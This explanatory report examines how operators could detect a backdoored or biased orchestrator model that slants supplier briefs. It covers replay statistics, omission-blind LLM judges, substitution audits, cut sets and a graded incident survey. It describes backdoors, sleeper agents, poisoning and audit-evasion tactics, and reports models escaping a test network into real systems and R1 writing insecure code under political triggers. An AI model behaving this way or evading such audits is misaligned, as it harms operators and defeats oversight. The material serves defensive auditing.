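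An average over 870 tasks won't reveal a backdoor that affects one contract in 10,000. To look for one, the operator could run each orchestrator 20 times on each of the most valuable contracts. If the suspect picks Birch 19 times on a contract and the reference picks it 10 times, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce such a gap only about once in 300 comparisons. But an operator who checks 50 contracts has about a 15% chance of seeing at least one such gap by luck, so any contract that shows one needs a second round of runs.

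### Scoring the briefs

The operator can also examine the briefs themselves. Ordinary software can record many of the relevant details, such as which supplier comes first, how many words each one gets, how old each audit is and which comparison period the brief sets. Here too, the operator usually needs a clean reference for comparison, because alphabetical order alone would put Alder first every time, even without any bias towards Alder. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows that checks on single steps can miss faults that appear only in the plan as a whole, so the operator should also score all the briefs for a task together.

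Software can't easily count what a brief leaves out. Another language model could read the request, the files and the brief, and report what is missing. The best evidence on whether this works comes from medicine. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI systems that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. They made 500 pairs of notes, each containing a correct note and a copy in which they had removed, added or altered a fact. A judge model then read the transcript and scored both notes.

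Eight versions of the judge scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was missing a fact. Ties counted as half, so guessing would score 50%. Asking the judge to look for missing information, sampling it eight times and optimising its prompt all failed to produce a usable detector. Fox and colleagues think this is because an omission leaves no text for the model to check. People don't seem to have this weakness. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the other errors.

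Detection improved when Fox and colleagues had the model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. Checking each fact separately caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Doing everything in a single prompt caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

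A detector that misses most omissions can still help an operator with many briefs. In the earlier example about repair times, a perfect detector would need about 160 runs of each orchestrator to tell a 30% omission rate from 45%. With the detection rates from the clinical notes, the first version would need about 1,400 runs of each and the second about 1,080. The second needs fewer despite its false alarms because they occur about equally often for both orchestrators and largely cancel out.

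But briefs may be harder to check than clinical notes. The transcript contains every fact that Fox and colleagues looked for, but the food manufacturer never mentioned repair times, so a list drawn from its request wouldn't include them. The files might include them, or the company could write its own checklist of what every machine purchase should cover. A list of facts can reveal only omissions, so it wouldn't expose the choice of a three-year comparison period.

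The format of the brief can make gaps easier to see. *AbsenceBench* (2025), a test of whether models notice missing text, found that they did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. An operator could get a similar effect by requiring the orchestrator to fill in a fixed form for each supplier, with fields for price, upkeep, audit date, delivery record and repair time, so that a person or a script could easily spot an empty field. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) offers some evidence that structure also reduces the slant. On all twelve models tested, a short request from the user removed the effect of sponsorship on product recommendations, except where the sponsored product was harmful. A preference trained into an orchestrator's weights might be harder to remove.

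Reading for slant without a checklist looks much less promising. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges reported bias in 49.3% to 61.1% of the debates that researchers had manipulated, but also in 48.6% of those they hadn't. The judges were even worse at identifying which side benefited. Those who did identify it were less likely to follow that side, so a warning that names the favoured supplier may help more than a general one.

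Automated judges have biases that the orchestrator could trigger, because it writes the text they read. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that models favoured answers labelled as recent or as written by an expert, and that their explanations rarely mentioned the label. In *Context Over Content* (2026), adding one sentence about the consequences of the verdict made judges more lenient towards the same answers, and their reasoning never mentioned that sentence. An operator can reduce this risk by removing such labels, and the suppliers' names, from the brief before the judge reads it.

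### A second opinion that bypasses the orchestrator

Sub-agents can catch some problems if they know what the user wanted. The harness, not the orchestrator, should send each of them the original request, since a modified orchestrator could shorten or reword it. A sub-agent could then do its part and list anything in the request that its brief doesn't cover. The operator can also add a standing instruction to judge the task independently. In the experiments on planners and executors, this instruction made sub-agents much less willing to carry out harmful requests.

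This gives every sub-agent more to read, means some will repeat each other's work, and exposes confidential requests to more models. It also doesn't help with questions that neither the user nor the orchestrator thought to ask.

A calculation that doesn't use a language model is harder to slant. But the statistical predictor in Wu and colleagues' exam experiments helped less when all the agents were biased, because more disagreements then went to a judging agent that was also biased. An operator should therefore send disagreements to a person, or at least to a model that hasn't read the orchestrator's briefs.

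For the packaging machines, a spreadsheet would do. With the prices given earlier, the two suppliers' total costs after t years, in millions of euros, are equal when:

$$1.00+0.06\,t=0.90+0.09\,t$$

Birch and Alder cost the same at three years and four months. Birch is cheaper before that and Alder afterwards, and over ten years Alder would save €200,000. A buyer who saw this would know that the recommendation depends on how long the company keeps the machine. But the spreadsheet works only because cost is easy to calculate, and the operator has no comparable formula for weighing a late delivery against an old safety audit.

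### Which model is running

A replay is of little use if the operator tests a different checkpoint from the one that is running. An operator who holds the file can check this with standard software. The publisher calculates a hash, a short string that in practice changes if anyone alters even one weight, and signs it with a private key. Anyone can then confirm that the stored file is the one the publisher signed. This would detect a checkpoint that an insider had overwritten after approval.

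A signature proves identity but not good behaviour, so it would still be valid if a vendor's fine-tune already favoured Birch when the vendor signed it. The hash also covers only the files that went into it. Matsuoka notes that a checkpoint with a clean hash can still run with a poisoned memory or a tampered harness. He therefore recommends hashing or signing the whole system, including adapters, prompt templates, plugins, tool definitions and approved memory, and treating any change as a new release. For an orchestrator, each change would then require a new replay.

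Zeng and colleagues advise companies to ask vendors for the declared base model, a list of modifications and any audit evidence. An auditor can then compare the model's weights with those of the declared base, and the operator can use the base as a rough reference for a replay. A vendor could lie about all three disclosures.

If the vendor hosts the model, the operator has no file to hash and must infer the model's identity from its answers. Researchers have worked mostly on a commercial version of this problem, in which a provider bills for one model and quietly answers some requests with a cheaper one. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, built a test for this that needs the weights of the claimed model but only text from the provider. It measures how surprising each answer is to the claimed model:

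$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

For each word-piece t in the answer, s is its improbability under the claimed model, H is the expected improbability if the claimed model had written it, and σ² is the variance. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the test first finds the temperature that brings the scores to around zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. A provider fails if it has more of these than the claimed model produces under a range of legitimate settings.

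Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 honest services, and none had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They then simulated a provider that replaces 10% of its answers. The table shows how often an audit of 200 requests detected the replacement when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Answers of up to 30 word-pieces | Answers of up to 400 word-pieces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |
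| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

Across the study's two claimed models, the new audit's detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases. This improves on an earlier test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the earlier test did no better than chance when a provider substituted only 20% of the answers, and that differences in the software that runs the model could also produce false results. The new audit costs less than 16 US cents in provider charges.

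But the table suggests that the test would have trouble detecting a modified orchestrator. The test did worst on the substitute most like the claimed model, and a light fine-tune with a slight preference for Birch would probably be even closer, since the original could easily have written most of its answers. The test also often flagged a provider that openly adds standing instructions to every request, and most commercial orchestrators have such instructions. Some products return only text that sub-agents wrote or edited, so the auditor may never see the orchestrator's own words.

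Chauvin and colleagues look for any change at all, which suits a small fine-tune better. They search for short prompts on which a model's two most likely first word-pieces are almost exactly tied. If their scores are a and b and the temperature is τ, the probability of the first is:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)/\tau}}$$

When the scores a and b are equal, each word-piece appears half the time. At a temperature of 0.002, a change in the weights that raises a by 0.01 makes the first word-piece appear 99.3% of the time. The tester therefore needs only five such prompts, with three answers each, to detect a tiny change in the model.

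The method scored 0.9 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, on nine open models that the researchers altered by varying amounts. It scored 0.87 even when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

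This check would give an operator good reason to repeat the replay, but not to accuse anyone, because new hardware or a harmless update can also change the output. A vendor that keeps retraining its orchestrator would set off the alarm regularly. If the test wrongly reported a change in even 1% of hourly checks, the operator would get about 88 false alarms a year, so it makes sense to wait until a change has lasted for several days. The method also compares the model only with its own past, so it would miss a preference for Birch that was already there at the first measurement.

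A dishonest vendor could also try to recognise the tests and answer them with the approved model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends test prompts that look like ordinary requests. Chauvin and colleagues use very short prompts that don't look like ordinary requests, although they mixed these prompts with simulated traffic in some of their experiments.

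### Cut sets and permissions

An operator can also limit the damage without knowing whether the orchestrator has been modified. Matsuoka analyses this with cut sets, which are groups of safeguards that together block every route to some harm. A cut set is minimal if removing any one safeguard reopens a route.

His example is a hidden rule that makes many agents destroy data at about the same time. Six conditions have to hold on every route:

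$$C=I\wedge D\wedge T\wedge A\wedge W\wedge U$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". A malicious rule is present (I), it survives until needed (D), and something triggers it (T). The harness lets the agent act (A), the agent can reach the data (W), and the operator fails to contain the damage or recover from it (U). The rule and its trigger must also reach many agents, which can happen in three ways. A popular checkpoint can carry the rule, and attackers can broadcast the trigger later. Attackers can also plant the rule in shared memory after release and then broadcast the trigger. Or infected agents can pass the attack to one another.

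Preventing any one of the six conditions blocks all three routes, so each is a minimal cut set. If the operator can't guarantee preventing any of them, it can instead stop both the broadcast triggers and the spread between agents, or stop poisoned releases, poisoned memory and the spread between agents. Scanning checkpoints alone is not enough, because a clean model can still pick up the rule from shared memory.

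For a single purchasing team the six conditions matter most, but some are harder to prevent than others. The operator could rule out I, D or T only by proving that no hidden rule exists or that nothing will trigger it, which the preceding evidence shows is hard. Ordinary software can enforce limits on A and W, and protected backups can limit U. The harness can cap spending, block payments to new accounts and keep passwords away from the orchestrator. A monitor on tool calls, like the one that caught the SilentCall upload, is another safeguard. Matsuoka stresses that these limits must operate outside the model. A line in the prompt that forbids large orders is not a safeguard if the modified orchestrator interprets it.

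These measures are worth having against a stolen password or a deleted database, but they do little about Birch. When Matsuoka applies his analysis to a model that can only chat, with no tools or credentials, the remaining danger is manipulated text. An orchestrator that slants its briefs needs only text. It has permission to write to sub-agents because that is its job, and the buyer then places the order willingly.

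Zeng and colleagues recommend human approval for consequential actions, but a buyer who reads reports slanted towards one option will probably approve that option. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an AI steered people towards sponsored products. Only 22.3% of participants in one version and 14.6% in another reported noticing any bias. Most kept their choice even after learning about the persuasion.

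The permissions that would help limit the orchestrator's discretion, unlike most permissions, which limit access to things like money or files. The harness could give every sub-agent the same documents, include a question about repair times every time, fix the comparison periods in advance and send the sub-agents' reports to the buyer unedited. Each rule removes a choice that a modified orchestrator could slant, but also some of the flexibility that made an orchestrator worth buying. This seems worthwhile for a company that buys similar machines every year, but it would work badly for open-ended research, where nobody knows the right questions until the work has begun.

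## What has been observed in deployed systems

These precautions guard against an attack that researchers know only from separate laboratory results. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case of the full sequence, in which many agents carry a dormant implant, a trigger reaches them, and they cause coordinated destruction. He also found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of a released checkpoint.

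The second finding matters more for orchestrators, since an orchestrator could mislead its sub-agents for years without destroying anything. But Matsuoka chose sources relevant to the steps of his scenario and didn't attempt an exhaustive survey, and he limits both findings to those sources. He was also looking for backdoors, not for a standing bias.

In November 2026 Microsoft published Lazarus, the attack that edits fewer than ten neurons. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) both report that the company had not seen attackers use it. Both articles rely on Microsoft, so they amount to one piece of evidence, and that evidence covers a single technique that the company had only just made public.

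### Grading the evidence

Matsuoka's scale also has a fourth level of evidence, for claims that no observation supports. The table gives an example of each level.

| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Researchers build an attack and measure it | The *Sleeper Agents* models |
| B | An unmodified system or official checkpoint behaves in a way that matters for security, without proof of malice | EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw that could leak data from a live service |
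| C | A confirmed malicious release, or real damage outside a laboratory | Malicious add-ons for agents in public registries |
| D | Somebody asserts a capability or motive without an observation | A claim that a vendor must have planted a backdoor, with no test behind it |

Each grade applies to only one step of an attack. Even if every step had happened in unrelated incidents, Matsuoka wouldn't count the whole attack as Level C until one real case included all of them. The success rates measured for separate steps may also change when an attacker combines the steps.

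Researchers have Level A evidence that fine-tuning can produce behaviour that benchmarks miss, and that a slanted summary can sway a clean agent. These results make an attack through a modified orchestrator plausible, but they don't show whether a preference trained into the orchestrator's weights would be strong enough to show in the briefs it writes.

### Attacks on the software around the models

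Level C cases involving AI agents exist, and most of those below come from Matsuoka's review. The two latest are in Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) and Kovacs's *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (2026).

| Case | What the attacker supplied or changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 harmful models on the Hugging Face hub | Code inside the model files | At least one gave an attacker remote access when it loaded |
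| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Instructions in an official release of a coding agent | A syntax error stopped an attempt to delete files and cloud resources |
| Nx, August 2025 | Ordinary software packages | Malware tried to use the victims' own coding agents to find sensitive files |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | About 323 packages, then the settings of coding agents and editors | A program that steals credentials ran again whenever a session began |
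| Fake Claude Code extension, October 2026 | An add-on that used Claude Code's name | It installed a lasting route into the computer |
| Microsoft's agent framework, November 2026 | Two releases of the package | They stole cloud credentials when Python started |

None of these attackers changed what a model had learned. The Hugging Face files most resemble a modified checkpoint, because victims were attacked through a model they downloaded, but the harm came from ordinary code that ran when the file loaded. Security tools can scan for such code, although some later packages evaded the hub's scanner.

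The Amazon Q case is closer to a slanted brief. An attacker used an access token with overly broad permissions to add text to an official release, and an unmodified model would then have received that text as instructions. Because of the syntax error, nobody found out whether the model would have followed them.

The same kind of access could let someone replace an orchestrator's weights. Pogorelec lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible ways to get that access. But a poisoned package is a simpler and more reliable way to steal passwords than a poisoned model, which might explain why attackers have concentrated on packages so far. It wouldn't explain the absence of slanted purchasing orchestrators, because stealing passwords wouldn't make a manufacturer prefer Birch.

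One study in Matsuoka's review gives a rough idea of how common malicious add-ons are. Researchers examined 98,380 public skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 1 in 630. They attributed more than half of these to a single actor. The true number may be higher, because they ran only the skills that an initial screening had flagged. The review has no comparable count for backdoored weights. Such a count would be much harder to make, because a reviewer can read a skill's instructions and watch its code run but has no equally direct way to read a checkpoint.

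In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their test network and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes model checkpoints. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days. Because an intruder in such systems might try to replace a popular model, the company's investigators checked the public models, datasets and packages, and found no unauthorised releases.

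The models in that incident had no known backdoor. OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test, and the models pursued the assigned goal far beyond its intended limits. Someone who saw only the record of their actions could easily have suspected sabotage.

### Deliberate changes to models and instructions

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's system prompt to direct it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person, but it promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

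In the Grok case, someone with inside access changed how a live system behaved. The change was to Grok's instructions rather than its weights, so xAI could correct it by restoring the text. It was also very conspicuous, because the subject kept appearing in answers where it didn't belong. Users would have had much less reason to notice if the change had only made Grok's answers slightly more one-sided when they raised the subject themselves.

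In 2023, researchers at the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it gave a false answer about the first person on the Moon. They called the edited model PoisonGPT and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name almost identical to EleutherAI's. On a benchmark for recognising toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points.

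PoisonGPT is now mainly of historical interest, since later experiments have planted far more dangerous behaviour in much better models. It showed that someone could upload an edited model to a public hub under a misleading name, and that a benchmark on another subject wouldn't expose the edit. But the uploaders were researchers making a point about security, so the model remains Level A evidence even though it appeared on a public site.

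The same caution applies to newer warnings about coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can let an attacker run code on a victim's computer. Three members of this Microsoft team also worked on the experiments by Syros and colleagues, which are Level A evidence too.

Poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints call for different precautions. If someone else has changed a checkpoint's weights, the operator can ask for the original and compare the two. But when a dataset is poisoned, the company training the model unknowingly plants the backdoor itself, so a valid signature on the finished checkpoint would not rule out a backdoor.

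### Politically sensitive subjects and DeepSeek-R1

Hidden weaknesses can also turn up in a model that nobody is known to have sabotaged. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1 in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned certain political subjects.

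CrowdStrike, a US security company, wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. Some versions said the code was for a particular kind of organisation, some added a place or group, and one added nothing. None of these details affected what the program had to do. CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. It ran the open weights directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't influence the result.

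R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the instructions had no added details, and in 27.2% when they said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the baseline; the absolute increase is about 8 percentage points.

The Tibet result is weaker evidence than it looks. That version of the instructions received 250 prompts, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers. If the baseline also comes from 250 prompts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time, or in three or four of 120 comparisons with no real effect. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several additions, including mentions of the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but doesn't say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. The pattern across related subjects is more convincing than the Tibet figure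 alone.

Another language model judged the code. A person scored 85 of the answers by the same rules, and compared with those scores, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. If the judge made mistakes equally often for every subject, its mistakes would make a real difference between subjects look smaller. But 85 answers are too few to establish whether the political subjects affected the judge as well.

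In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website in a prompt that contained several of the sensitive subjects. The site had a working sign-up form, a database and a page for administrators, but no real login protection, so anyone could open the administrators' page and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws each time. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but much less serious ones. An acceptance test that checked only whether the pages worked might have passed both sites.

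CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training R1 to do so may have taught it negative associations with certain groups. Those associations could have affected the code it writes. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others.

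R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always complied. In some cases it planned the whole program in its written reasoning and then declined to write it. An operator would soon notice this many refusals, but not a modest rise in security flaws.

This is Level B evidence by Matsuoka's definitions. CrowdStrike tested code, not briefs, and R1 had no sub-agents to direct. The result still matters for auditing an orchestrator because a released model had a weakness that appeared with particular subjects and that ordinary coding scores wouldn't reveal. CrowdStrike recommends testing agents in the environment where they will work.

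The same weakness appeared, often more strongly, in a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on R1's answers. A company that builds its orchestrator from such a model could inherit a bias from R1 without running R1.

An operator who suspected a particular subject could test for a similar effect. Detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power would take about 410 independent answers with the subject and 410 without it. With no particular subject in mind, the operator would have to test many, as CrowdStrike did.

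### How much the lack of cases tells an operator

The value of a missing report depends on how likely someone would have been to make one. Suppose that k modified orchestrators are in use and that each has had a chance q of public exposure by now, independently of the others. The chance that no case has become public is:

$$P(\text{no public case})=(1-q)^k$$

The table shows how many cases there would have to be before the chance that none would be exposed fell below 5%. The exposure rates are invented.

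| Chance that any one case has become public | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |

The lack of reports would be good evidence that modified orchestrators are rare if exposure were likely. But if only 1 case in 1,000 came to light, several hundred could easily be in use without a public report. An orchestrator that made its sub-agents upload passwords would probably be nearer the top of the table, because uploads leave traces in network records. One that slightly favoured Birch would probably be nearer the bottom.

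Operators would probably detect a slight bias only rarely. Syros and colleagues note that no established procedure can certify a downloaded checkpoint as free of backdoors. Operators also neglect much easier precautions. Matsuoka cites a study of a worm that spread between agents running on OpenClaw, a popular harness. In tests, isolating the agents in a sandbox stopped the worm completely, but none of the 82 public configurations examined had the sandbox turned on. A large company may be more careful than people who publish their settings, but operators who leave the sandbox off seem unlikely to replay hundreds of purchases with a clean reference model.

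A company can miss even flagrant behaviour in records it already has. After the OpenAI incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its own and found six, or about 1 in 23,500, in which its models had compromised real organisations' systems. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. At least two of the affected organisations hadn't detected the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them. A slanted comparison period would be much harder to notice than these intrusions.

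None of this is evidence that modified orchestrators exist. Poor detection makes the lack of reports less reassuring, but it doesn't make an attack more likely. If an operator took the lack of reports as a sign of skilful concealment, no evidence could remove their suspicion.

To confirm the first case, investigators would have to keep the suspect checkpoint and the team's logs, and use a replay to trace a biased recommendation to the weights. To call it sabotage, they would also need evidence of who changed the weights and why. An operator that found a bias and switched vendors would solve its own problem, but might discard the evidence others would need to recognise the case.
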